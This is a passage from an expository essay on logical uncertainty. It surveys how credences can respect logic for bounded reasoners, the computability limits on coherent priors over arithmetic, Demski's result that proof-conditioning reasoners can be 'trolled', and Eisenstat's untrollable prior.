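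However, the last row of the table is a problem, because Personal Probabilism permits a credence of 1 there. The weighted average may give no weight to an open world. Someone who is certain for no good reason that the digit is odd expects to gain nothing by checking. The rule therefore counts a failure to check as a fault in lazy people who know they are ignorant, but not in lazy dogmatists.

Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem for accuracy, which says that nobody expects learning to make their credences less accurate. A credence of 0.5 that the digit is odd has an expected Brier score of 0.25, which falls to 0 after the computation. To compare this gain with the cost of the computation, we need to put a dollar value on accuracy. Someone who would pay $40 for a full point of accuracy should spend up to $10 on computing the digit, even if there is no prize.

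Good's theorem assumes that the person has a credence in each single world, while Personal Probabilism often allows many weightings of the worlds. Pettigrew's solution requires people to think only if the gain exceeds the cost on every weighting that fits their credences. This can demand very little. Suppose someone has credences of 0.5 in each of two sentences, A and B, has no opinion about how they are related, and can win $100 by correctly saying whether A and B have the same truth value. If the weights treat the sentences as independent, finding out is worth $50. But weights of one half on "both true" and one half on "both false" also fit the credences, and on those weights finding out is worth nothing. So the person is not obliged to check, even if checking is free.

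There is also a regress, because deciding whether to think takes thought. Suppose the contestant with a credence of 0.5 does not know what the computation will cost, and thinks $20 and $80 equally likely. Computing regardless is worth $100 minus an average cost of $50, which equals the $50 expected from guessing. A contestant who finds out the cost first will compute if it is $20, for a net $80, and guess if it is $80, for $50. The average is $65, so finding out is worth up to $15. But this calculation also took effort, and the contestant should first have asked whether it was worth doing. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, concede that at some point people must simply choose, without weighing the effort of the thinking that led to the choice. They treat expected utility as a standard by which a theorist judges decisions from outside, and the person deciding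 need not calculate it. This stops the regress for the theorist but leaves the contestant without advice on whether to compute.

### Requiring some logic but not all of it

A natural way to strengthen Personal Probabilism would be to require people to respect only the obvious entailments. Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can be held to exactly this standard. If someone respects each obvious step from S₁ to S₁₀₀, their credences can never fall along the chain, so they also respect the entailment from S₁ to S₁₀₀, which may be far from obvious. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* shows that impossible worlds face the same obstacle, because a world that contains everything that follows trivially from its contents contains everything that follows at all. There are several ways around this obstacle.

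Dogramaci's norms require people to become certain of a claim on the basis of their evidence if they are considering the claim (or ought to be) and the evidence puts them in a position to know it. A detective who can know that exactly one of the butler and the maid did it must adjust the two credences until they add up to 1. Under these norms, a student who understands a proof and still doubts its conclusion is at fault, and refusing to believe the conclusion doesn't excuse the doubt. The norms' demands depend heavily on what someone is "in a position to know". Dogramaci includes conclusions that are a simple step away and excludes remote ones that the person has no proof of, but gives no analysis of the notion. Without a limit on how many simple steps count, the norms would again require omniscience.

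Skipper and Bjerring explicitly limit their agents to at most n steps of reasoning with a fixed list of inference rules. The open worlds are lists of sentences, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and reasoning adds sentences to them. Suppose one world has a weight of 0.6 and contains "A" and "if A then B", and another has a weight of 0.4 and contains "if A then B" and "not B". Since "B" is in neither list, the agent's credence in B is 0. One step of reasoning adds "B" to the first list, and the credence rises to 0.6.

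If B follows from A within n steps, someone with a credence of x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B by reasoning for n steps. If each link in the chain of a hundred sentences takes one step and n is 10, the person can get from S₁ to S₁₁ but not to S₁₀₀. Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what agents can infer, not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that people should not draw every inference they can, because doing so would fill their minds with trivialities, and that choosing among inferences isn't the job of a formal theory. Pettigrew regards the two projects as complementary. Good's theorem can help someone decide which inferences are worth the effort, and the step-bounded model describes how that person draws them.

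Elga and Rayo instead give one person several sets of credences, each for use in different circumstances, and call such a mind fragmented. For example, two people are trying to find a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it ends in MT, but only one of them thinks of it. The other has the information when writing an essay but not when solving the puzzle.

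Each set of credences is coherent over possible worlds, but these include worlds where "and", "or" and "not" do not work in the usual way. When people attend to particular sentences, they must be certain that these words work normally as applied to those sentences. Elga and Rayo's example is a bet that Moriarty offers to Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

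((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson does not see this immediately. He works through it:

1. He attends to "S" and "not W", and so learns that "S and not W" is true exactly when it is sunny and not windy.
2. He attends to that sentence together with "S", and learns that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when it is sunny.
3. In the same way he learns that "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when it is windy.
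4. The remaining part denies that it is both, so the whole sentence cannot be true, and he declines the bet.

At each step, Watson conditions all his sets of credences on what he has just learned. Whether to keep thinking is a choice like any other. If his first credence in the sentence is 0.2, for example, his expected gain from the bet is 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he could learn the answer before betting, his expected gain would be 0.2 × £95 = £19, so he should spend up to £4 on thinking.

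Fragmentation explains how someone can accept each link of the long chain when asked about it and still doubt S₁₀₀. But people in the simple model never forget, so once they have attended to every link, they must combine all ninety-nine, as under Personal Probabilism. Elga and Rayo treat perfect memory as a simplification that they could drop. They also report an example from Dogramaci in which the model requires too much. A poker player gives the correct credences of 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. The model then immediately requires a credence of exactly 16/52 in "an ace or a heart", although most people would need a moment to work this out.

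All these proposals let us criticise someone for missing an easy inference, but none implies that someone who has not computed the digit should prefer a credence of 0.1 to one of 0.9.

### How incoherent is too incoherent?

Another approach keeps coherence as the standard and measures how far people fall short of it. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed using the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. The person in the earlier example knows that C is "A or B" and that A and B exclude each other, but has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in C. Three bets with stakes of $100 each guarantee this person a loss of $20, or 6.7 cents per dollar staked. For someone with credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in the same sentences, the same three bets guarantee a loss of $160, or 53 cents per dollar.

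We can also measure the distance to the nearest coherent credences. The first person can become coherent by changing each credence by 0.067, and the second by changing each by 0.53. These figures match those for the bets, and they always do if we count the total stakes for the bets and the largest single change for the credences.

The philosopher Julia Staffel uses measures of this kind to argue that people benefit from getting closer to coherence even if they never reach it. If the first person moves halfway, to credences of about 0.467, 0.267 and 0.633, the guaranteed loss falls to 3.3 cents per dollar and the Brier score improves by 0.01 in every open world.

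The result for D also depends on which worlds we count. If we count every world open to someone who has not computed the digit, credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in D are both coherent. If we count only worlds that obey arithmetic, a credence of 0.1 is off by 0.1 if D is false and by 0.9 if D is true. The measure is then the same as plain inaccuracy, and nobody can calculate it without first finding the digit.

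### Is omniscience still the ideal?

Measuring people's distance from full logical coherence makes sense if such coherence is an ideal worth approaching. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies has to explain why the ideal includes knowing all of logic but not all the facts about the world. Someone whom a demon deceives with false sights and sounds can remain perfectly rational, but Smithies thinks the demon would damage the victim's rationality by making contradictions seem true. Smithies proposes that experience justifies beliefs about the world, while the logical facts themselves justify beliefs about logic. Everyone therefore has a complete justification for every logical truth, even without a proof. Smithies grants that no human could meet this ideal, but points out that some people cannot help being irrational, such as patients with Capgras delusion who believe that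 an impostor has replaced their spouse.

Dogramaci objects that an ideally rational person is someone who obeys every norm of rationality. "Calculate faster" is not one of those norms, so such a person might still think slowly. Christensen had compared the ideal to perfect chess, which is beyond even Garry Kasparov. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move, but a believer can leave a question alone. This is a good reply for questions that can be left alone, but it does not help someone who must accept or refuse a ticket on D.

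Pettigrew derives the same contrast between logic and observation from the time and effort each takes. For a being that reasons instantly and effortlessly, the accuracy version of Good's theorem favours learning every logical truth it is uncertain about. Observation still takes effort, so the being need not know every fact about the world. This seems a better defence than Smithies's, because it also explains why people, for whom reasoning takes time and effort, may leave some logical truths unlearned. It assumes that the being starts without unfounded certainties, since someone already certain of a falsehood expects no gain from checking it.

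Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, argues against the ideal with a case adapted from Christensen. Dr. Smart, who never makes mistakes in logic, has written down a correct proof of L. She then learns that someone slipped her a drug that usually ruins logical reasoning. The drug did not affect her, but she has no independent reason to think so. She can stay certain of L only by dismissing strong evidence without grounds, but if she lowers her credence, she is no longer omniscient.

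Smithies answers that she should doubt her proof and remain certain of L. Skipper replies that she would then have to consider herself lucky, since she would believe that a flawed proof had led her to a truth. If the same thing happened with ten theorems, and flawed proofs reached true conclusions half the time, she would have to believe in a coincidence with a chance of about one in a thousand. Christensen himself suggests that she must violate one of three requirements: omniscience, the duty to follow her evidence, or the duty to make her beliefs fit her opinion of what she should believe. Skipper finds this incomplete, because it seems clear that she should give up omniscience.

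Skipper suggests that logic may restrict how people should reason without restricting what they may believe at the end, which is close to Dogramaci's view. The example is also a problem for Personal Probabilism. Dr. Smart's proof ruled out the worlds in which L is false. Mathematicians who hear that a proof may have a gap need a rule for restoring the worlds it ruled out, but Pettigrew's account, in which learning only removes worlds, has no such rule.

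## Can a computable set of credences respect every theorem?

The second family of criteria compares credences with what can be proved, instead of with the worlds a person has left open. The strictest of these criteria demand certainty in everything that a stated set of axioms can prove, which rules out any doubt about the 87,653rd digit of π. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, treats such credences as the state of someone who has thought forever, has proved everything provable, and is uncertain only about what the axioms leave open. Nobody can reach that state, but it is still worth studying because a program might approach it. How closely a program can do so depends on which conditions we impose.

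### Three conditions

With Peano arithmetic as the axioms, the conditions are:

1. **Certainty in theorems.** If the axioms prove A, then Pr(A) = 1.
2. **Additivity.** If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B).
3. **Gaifman's condition.** The credence in "some number has property F" is the limit of the credences in "0 has F", "0 or 1 has F", "0, 1 or 2 has F", and so on.

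Haim Gaifman introduced the third condition in 1964. An equivalent version for general claims says that the credence in "every number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the credence in "all the numbers from 0 to n have F".

The third condition seems harmless. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that some number has F, but never more than 0.2 that one of the first n numbers has it, however large n is. They then have a credence of at least 0.1 that a number has F but can't be reached by counting up from 0, even though counting eventually reaches every number. The axioms don't exclude this possibility, because they also hold in "nonstandard" structures, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. The coherent reasoner that Yuan describes can still be unsure which structure is the real one, and Gaifman's condition removes that uncertainty.

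### Gödel and Tarski

Two theorems from the 1930s limit what computable credences can do. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if a program could print a consistent list of axioms that includes Peano arithmetic, then there is a sentence of arithmetic that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Adding this sentence as an axiom doesn't help, because the theorem applies to the longer list too. A completion of Peano arithmetic is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Gödel's theorem implies that no program can print a completion.

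Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. A formula defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly the numbers in that set, as "x is above 1 and has no divisors except 1 and x" defines the primes. If we give each sentence its own number, claims about sentences become claims about numbers, so a formula can also define a set of sentences. If a formula defined the set of true sentences, we could use it to write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was false.

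Being undefinable in arithmetic is a much stronger condition than being uncomputable. Everything a program can compute is definable in arithmetic, and so are many things that no program can compute, such as the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic.

### How Gaifman's condition turns credence into truth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these aims conflict. Its first main result is that credences over arithmetic that satisfy all three conditions must assign 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. The proof works up from simple sentences to complicated ones.

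1. A calculation can settle whether 100 is the sum of two primes, so the axioms prove or refute this claim and its credence is 1 or 0.
2. Now take "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". If there is such a number, a long enough list includes it, and the credence in that list is 1. If there is none, the axioms refute every list and the limit is 0.
3. The negation of this sentence is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By additivity its credence is also 1 or 0, whichever matches the truth.
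4. The next layer contains claims such as "there is a number above which no two primes differ by 2", which is the negation of the twin prime conjecture. Each instance, "no two primes above n differ by 2", is a claim of the kind in step 3, so its credence already matches the truth. Gaifman's condition then fixes the credence in the whole claim as in step 2.

Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one built up in layers like these, so the argument covers them all. A reasoner of this kind would be certain of every true conjecture, including those that can't be proved or refuted from the axioms. If a formula of arithmetic defined these credences, "the credence in this sentence is 1" would define truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.

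Dropping the third condition does not help if the first two refer to truth instead of proof. Mercier and colleagues prove that Gaifman's condition follows if a reasoner considers only structures whose objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gaifman and Marc Snir, who worked in such a framework in 1982, knew about the problem with definability. They proposed counting credences as definable if a formula defines them for simple observational sentences, whose credences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these simple sentences contain almost no arithmetic, which was there to make the language richer.

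### Provability in place of truth

This leaves credences that satisfy only the first two conditions as stated above, in terms of proof. Mercier and colleagues call them deductively closed. Some of them are limit-computable, which means that a program can approach them by successive guesses but there is no point at which one knows how close the guess is. The simplest example uses a method for building completions:

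1. Start with the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and put all sentences in a list.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. If the sentences accepted so far refute it, accept its negation. Otherwise accept the sentence.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

A reasoner can give credence 1 to every accepted sentence, which includes all the theorems, and 0 to the rest. These credences are also additive, because two sentences that exclude each other are never both accepted, and "A or B" is accepted only if at least one of A and B is.

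No program can carry out step 2 directly, because failing to find a refutation does not show that none exists. But a program can guess by searching the first n possible proofs on day n and provisionally accepting any sentence for which it finds no refutation. If it later finds a refutation, it reverses that verdict and reconsiders its verdicts on all later sentences. It can reverse its verdict on the first sentence at most once, on the second at most three times and on the tenth at most 1,023 times, so every verdict eventually settles.

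Conditioning cannot change credences of 0 and 1, so Mercier and colleagues average several completions. They add symbols to the language for observations such as the results of coin tosses. One completion might start from the theorems plus "the first toss lands heads", and another from the theorems plus "the first toss lands tails". With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the credence in heads is 0.6, every theorem still has credence 1, and the averaged credences remain limit-computable.

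Their last theorem shows that nothing better is possible. Suppose a program could compute deductively closed credences to any desired accuracy. We could use it to print a completion of Peano arithmetic:

1. The credences in the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Compute both to within 0.1, and keep one whose computed value is at least 0.4. Its true credence must be above 0.
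2. The credence in everything kept so far is the sum of two parts, one where the next sentence is also true and one where it is false. At least one part is above 0. Compute both more and more accurately until one is clearly positive, and keep the sentence or its negation accordingly.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The procedure never keeps the negation of a theorem or a contradictory set of sentences, because each has credence 0. The sentences it keeps therefore form a completion, and by Gödel's theorem no program can print one.

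Giving ever better lower bounds on each credence ("the credence is at least 0.3") is no easier than computing the credences themselves. A lower bound of 0.3 on "not A" is also an upper bound of 0.7 on A, so a program whose lower bounds approach the credence for every sentence would let us compute every credence.

A program can still give coherent credences to claims about individual digits of π, because it can compute the digits. The difficulty arises with sentences about all numbers, for which a search for a proof or a counterexample may never end.

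### Learning from examples

Without Gaifman's condition, a reasoner may be unable to learn general claims from their instances. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in "every swan is white". This claim entails that the first n swans are white, so

Pr(all white given the first n white) = Pr(all white)/Pr(first n white).

If the denominator falls towards 0.2 as n grows, the credence rises towards 1. If it falls only to 0.25, the credence never gets above 0.8. The difference of 0.05 is the credence in the hypothesis that there is a swan of another colour that never appears on the list, which Gaifman's condition excludes.

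Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove that Gaifman's condition and a form of non-dogmatism are together necessary and sufficient for learning of this kind. Non-dogmatism is the principle that nobody should be certain that a claim is true or false without proof. They also construct a prior (a set of starting credences) with both properties, using only structures in which every false general claim has a named counterexample.

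1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one such structure.
2. For the i-th sentence, choose a structure in which it is true and give that structure a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true.

Every sentence on the list gets some credence, which enough evidence can raise. But the list leaves out some sentences that nobody can refute. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Someone certain of its axioms might therefore want to give a little credence to "these axioms lead to a contradiction". Gaifman's condition rules this out, because for each particular proof, the axioms can be used to show that it does not end in a contradiction.

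No program can carry out the first step of the recipe. Once this prior is conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic, the collapse result applies and its credences become the truth values, which no program can approximate even in the limit. The recipe therefore describes how someone who already knew all of arithmetic could learn empirical facts, such as facts about swans.

A more modest aim is to learn only claims like Goldbach's conjecture, where a program can check each instance. Logicians call these Π₁ sentences. The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ sentence, which says that for every number there is another that stands in some relation to it that a program can check. But a reasoner who learns all the Π₁ truths must get some Π₂ sentences wrong.

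Suppose a program's guesses converge to coherent credences that give 1 to every true Π₁ sentence. The diagonal construction behind Tarski's theorem also yields a Π₂ sentence S equivalent to "for every ε > 0, the guesses for S fall below ε infinitely often". Since the guesses converge, S is true exactly when its credence is 0.

1. Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, the guesses for S stay above some positive number.
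2. Once we name the day and the number, this is a true Π₁ sentence, so it has credence 1. It entails "not S", so S has credence 0.
3. But then the guesses for S approach 0, which contradicts step 1. So S is true, and its credence is 0.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a result of this kind at a workshop in July 2013. They showed that some short, true Π₂ sentences get arbitrarily low credences in the limit. The proof needs only some plausible coherence properties, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014). Garrabrant and colleagues write in *Logical Induction* that no ideal set of credences with a computable approximation can be non-dogmatic, learn universal claims from their instances and be even weakly coherent all at once.

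This seems a strong reason to give up certainty from instances. Mathematicians who have checked Goldbach's conjecture for a vast range of numbers can be very confident of it without being certain. But a reasoner who gives a truth credence 0 can never correct that error by conditioning on later evidence.

### Random theories

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), had already described a prior that makes this choice. It comes from an imaginary process that builds a theory at random:

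1. Draw a sentence at random, one symbol at a time, so that short sentences come up more often than long ones.
2. Add it to the theory if it is consistent with the sentences already there, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat forever.

The credence in a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A contradiction never enters the theory, so its credence is 0. A logical truth is consistent with whatever the theory already contains, so the process eventually adds it, and its credence is 1. If A and B exclude each other, no theory contains both, and any theory that contains "A or B" eventually contains one of them. The credence in "A or B" is therefore the sum of the credences in A and B.

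For example, suppose the process can draw only A, "not A", B and "not B", each with probability 1/4, and that A entails B.

| First draw | What the theory ends up with |
|---|---|
| A | A and B |
| not A | "not A", with B or "not B" equally likely |
| B | B, with A or "not A" equally likely |
| not B | "not A" and "not B" |

The credence in A is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the credence in B is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. Without the entailment, both would be 1/2.

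Again, no program can check consistency outright, so Demski approximates the prior by sampling. In round t, the program draws sentences until its theory contains either A or "not A". After each draw, it spends time t looking for a contradiction and removes the last sentence if it finds one. The share of rounds that end with A converges to the credence in A, because the program finds any given contradiction once t is large enough. In the example, a program that had not yet found the entailment would put both credences near 1/2.

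The prior is non-dogmatic and limit-computable, so it cannot learn every universal claim from instances. A growing list of instances never contradicts "there is an exception somewhere", and the process always has some chance of drawing that sentence.

Demski's prior also handles statistics badly. Hahn proposes in a workshop note that someone who learns that 90% of a list of statements are true should have a credence of about 0.9 in any particular one, unless logic demands otherwise. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes a test case in which exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100 have some property. According to the report, Demski's prior gives a credence of about 0.5 that an arbitrary number in this range has the property. The 90% figure is consistent with either answer for any single number, and the process behind the prior is about as likely to draw one answer as the other.

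### What is a limit worth to someone who must act today?

Knowing where their credences will end up doesn't help a person who has to accept or refuse the ticket on D, the claim about a digit of π. A program could give D a credence of 0.9 for years, compute the digit, and switch to 0 or 1. *Inductive Coherence* points out that this behaviour is compatible with coherence in the limit.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings a limit-computable credence is as useless as an undefinable one. They compare it with statistical methods that are only guaranteed to work for very large samples. Scientists use these methods with confidence because they know roughly how fast the errors shrink. No such knowledge is possible for deductively closed credences. If a program could find, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the guess stays within that margin of its limit,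 it could compute the credences themselves. "As useless" goes a little too far, since one can run the approximation and correct it as proofs arrive. But any merit in today's guesses has to come from some further requirement.

Lopez-Wild concludes in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that if no computable agent can meet a requirement, it is not a requirement for any real agent. Jennifer Carr had defended ideal norms by arguing that it is a matter of convention which human limitations count as an excuse. Lopez-Wild replies that the limits of computation are the same for people, laptops and dogs. Together with the 2026 theorem, this is a good argument that nobody is obliged to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic. The argument doesn't apply to the person with the ticket on D, because a computable agent can find the digit and the only obstacle is time.

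Later proposals aim to constrain the guesses themselves. *Inductive Coherence* also requires credences to respect certain patterns. Suppose an efficient program lists triples of sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. The sum of the credences in the n-th triple on day n must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. Logical inductors, which Garrabrant and colleagues define through a market, extend this idea to many more patterns. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes another prior based on random sentences, but a program can compute this one's credences to any accuracy. By the theorem of Mercier and colleagues, this prior therefore cannot assign credence 1 to every theorem in advance.

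| Proposal | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of Hutter and colleagues | Coherence, non-dogmatism, learning from instances | Any approximation by a program |
| Single completion of Mercier and colleagues | Coherence, limit-computability | Non-dogmatism, learning from instances |
| Prior of Demski | Coherence, non-dogmatism, limit-computability | Certainty from instances |
| Algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* | The same as Demski's, plus early recognition of some patterns | Certainty from instances |
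| Logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues | Coherence in the limit, non-dogmatism, many more patterns | Certainty from instances |
| Prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician* | Credences computable to any accuracy | Certainty in theorems before anyone proves them |

Mercier and colleagues suggest an approach similar to the last row. It would require only that someone who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B, not that they be certain of all theorems. Garber's rule for Einstein was much the same.

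## Can credences follow only the proofs found so far?

A program that searches for proofs can keep a list of the theorems it has found, and this list is always finite. We can therefore require that credences fit the list and change when it grows, without requiring certainty in every theorem. The impossibility results for full coherence with arithmetic don't rule this out, because a truth table can show whether finitely many sentences contradict one another by the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

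### A limited stock of sentences

In 2004, Haim Gaifman proposed local probability as an alternative for bounded reasoners. A local probability covers only the limited set of sentences the reasoner is considering and their combinations, and it has to be consistent with only a limited amount of deduction. Two equivalent sentences may have different credences until the reasoner's deductions connect them. Within these limits, the ordinary axioms of probability hold.

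Suppose nobody has tested a certain hundred-digit number N for divisors. The stock consists of "N is prime", "N is even" and "N is divisible by 3", and the only deductions are that a prime of this size is neither even nor divisible by 3. The credences might be 1/230, 1/2 and 1/3, with the two kinds of divisibility independent. A reasoner who sees that the last digit is odd conditions on this, which doubles the credence that N is prime to 1/115. If the digits also show that N is not divisible by 3, the credence rises to about 1/77. If N is a product of two large primes, the multiplication that would show this is not in the stock, so it does not constrain the credences.

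Paul Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014) has a similar aim but uses a much richer language. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano suggests a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", and updates them on observations. The hard part is relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough that a bounded reasoner can meet it, while keeping useful inferences. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. For example, a child who lays out seven rows of eight pebbles and counts 56 has evidence that 7 × 8 = 56.

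Garrabrant and colleagues group this proposal with Hacking's and with Demski's random theories. All three let the credence in A exceed the credence in B until someone proves that A implies B. They leave open what to believe before the proof, even when one suspects the implication. In the example of N, local coherence would have permitted a first credence of either 0.3 or 1/230 that N is prime.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, object that weakened rules like Gaifman's and Garber's are still too restrictive, because a person's actual ignorance need not match any of them. Garber's physicist, for example, may doubt what a theory entails but must be certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not", including one with a hundred sentence letters, whose truth table has 2^100 rows. Hacking avoids this objection by letting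 each person's own thinking determine the worlds, but Seidenfeld and colleagues then ask what difference remains between coherent and incoherent credences. I think the objection is sound for people. It has much less force against a program, whose designer can decide what is in the stock and which deductions count.

They also object that none of these proposals includes a decision theory. Elga and Rayo have since supplied one for their fragmented model.

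Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to let people be incoherent and measure by how much. One of their results supports conditioning even for people with incoherent credences. Suppose someone gives credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. A bookmaker asks them to price a bet on the third that is void if the second is true. Conditioning as if the credences were coherent gives 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6, and this price does not increase the rate of loss that the bookmaker can guarantee for them.

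### What a proved implication does

Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in each of two sentences, A and B, and treats them as independent. They then learn of a proof that A implies B. The proof rules out the case where A is true and B is false, so they redistribute that case's probability among the other three in proportion to the probabilities those already had.

| World | Weight before | Weight after |
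|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Only A true | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only B true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither true | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Ordinary conditioning on "A implies B" raises the person's credence in B to 2/3 and lowers their credence in A to 1/3. They can condition on it because here it just means "not A, or B", in which they already had a credence of 3/4. B becomes more likely because it must now be true if A is, and A becomes less likely because it must now be false if B is.

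The size of the loss is easiest to see in odds, the ratio of the credence in A to the credence in its negation. The proof removes some of the worlds where A is true and none of the worlds where it is false, so

new odds of A = old odds of A × Pr(B given A).

In the example the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2. If B was already certain given A, nothing changes.

Real mathematicians react this way. According to the axiom of choice, for any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each. Banach and Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size. Someone who had given the axiom a credence of 0.9, and the doubling of the ball only 0.2 if the axiom was true, should respond to the proof by cutting the axiom's odds from 9:1 to 1.8:1, or a credence of about 0.64.

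The fall in the credence of A may be temporary. If B is proved later, the proof removes the world where neither sentence is true. The two remaining worlds have equal weight, so the credence of A returns to 1/2. If B had been proved first, the credence of A would have stayed at 1/2 throughout, because "A implies B" follows from B.

### How true theorems can mislead

Demski (2016), in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, turned this temporary fall into a general problem. A "troll" in Demski's sense never lies, and shows a mathematician only correct proofs, but chooses which ones to show and when. In the simplest version of the argument, which is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, the assumptions are:

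1. The credences cover the sentences of Peano arithmetic, and a program can compute them.
2. They are coherent as far as "and", "or" and "not" are concerned.
3. No theorem of Peano arithmetic has credence 0. Demski calls this weak non-dogmatism.
4. The mathematician conditions on each theorem as it arrives.

For any sentence x whose credence is strictly between 0 and 1, the troll can choose theorems that bring the credence in x arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

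1. There is a theorem t whose credence, given x, is at most 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would be above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would be below it. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by computing credences, and a relative of Gödel's theorem shows that no program which always halts can do this.
2. The troll keeps t back and shows a proof of "x implies t". This is a theorem too, because anything implies a theorem.
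3. By the formula for odds, the odds of x fall by at least half.
4. The new credences still satisfy the assumptions, so the troll can find another such theorem and repeat the trick.
5. To raise x, the troll does the same to "not x".

Ten rounds bring x from even odds to below one in a thousand. If each round in the other direction exactly doubles the odds, twenty such rounds can then bring x above 0.999, and the troll can start again. A later proof of a round's t would undo that round's effect, as in the example of A and B, but by then the troll has new theorems to use.

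Demski's main theorem concerns a mathematician who conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. Assumption 2 then becomes coherence with GLS, a logic for statements about provability in which whatever is provable is true. The troll can push the credence in x as low as desired if the credence in "x cannot be refuted" is strictly between 0 and 1, and as high as desired if the credence in "x is provable" is strictly between 0 and 1. Given any sequence of such updates, someone can insert further theorems so that the credence in some sentence never converges.

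Besides sentences that the axioms leave undecided, which nobody will ever prove wrong, the troll can manipulate credences in many sentences that have a proof or a refutation, until someone finds it. The troll doesn't need enormous resources either. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, a follow-up from May 2016, Demski points out that the factor of 1/2 is not essential, so a weaker troll can use theorems that each have less effect. For example, if each theorem multiplies the odds by 0.9, 22 of them cut the odds tenfold. Demski had hoped to show that a successful troll needs more computing power than its target, but the follow-up sketches a result that counts against this.

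A bigger worry than deliberate deception is that mathematicians may mislead themselves in the same way, because they choose which proofs to look for. Someone who keeps deriving strange consequences from a conjecture may be doing this.

Demski had a reason for using conditioning, even though dropping it is the obvious remedy. Before a proof arrives, a reasoner can plan how to respond to it, and conditioning looks like the best response in advance. A program that responded differently would therefore have grounds to rewrite itself. In June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called GLS-coherence a highly questionable choice as a model of bounded rationality. The eventual solution still used conditioning, but on a different sentence.

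### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found this solution, and Demski published it in 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The solution reuses the random process behind Demski's earlier prior, with two changes. First, the process now discards a sentence only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are enough to show that it contradicts the earlier ones. Second, the order of the draws now represents the order in which someone will announce proved sentences. Each sentence S has a fixed, positive probability μ(S) of being drawn.

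The prior therefore gives a probability both to S, which counts as true if it appears anywhere in the sequence, and to "the fifth sentence announced is S". When a proof of S arrives as the fifth announcement, the reasoner conditions on the second statement. If it conditioned only on S, it would be vulnerable to the troll again, because this prior satisfies Demski's other assumptions.

The change works because the next draw always comes from the same distribution, whatever implications have already appeared. If nothing announced so far settles S, the next sentence is S with probability at least μ(S) and "not S" with probability at least μ(not S). The credence in S therefore stays between μ(S) and 1 − μ(not S).

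Suppose someone has announced ten implications, from "A implies B₁" to "A implies B₁₀", and the process is equally likely to draw any of the other sentences, which are A, the ten B's and the negations of all eleven. A turns out true if the process draws it before "not A" and before it accepts the negation of any B, which has a probability of about 1/11. If A and the B's were instead independent with probability 1/2 each, conditioning on the ten implications alone would give A a probability of 1/1025.

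Bounds alone would still allow a credence to fluctuate between them forever. The argument that it converges starts with a sentence S and a small margin ε.

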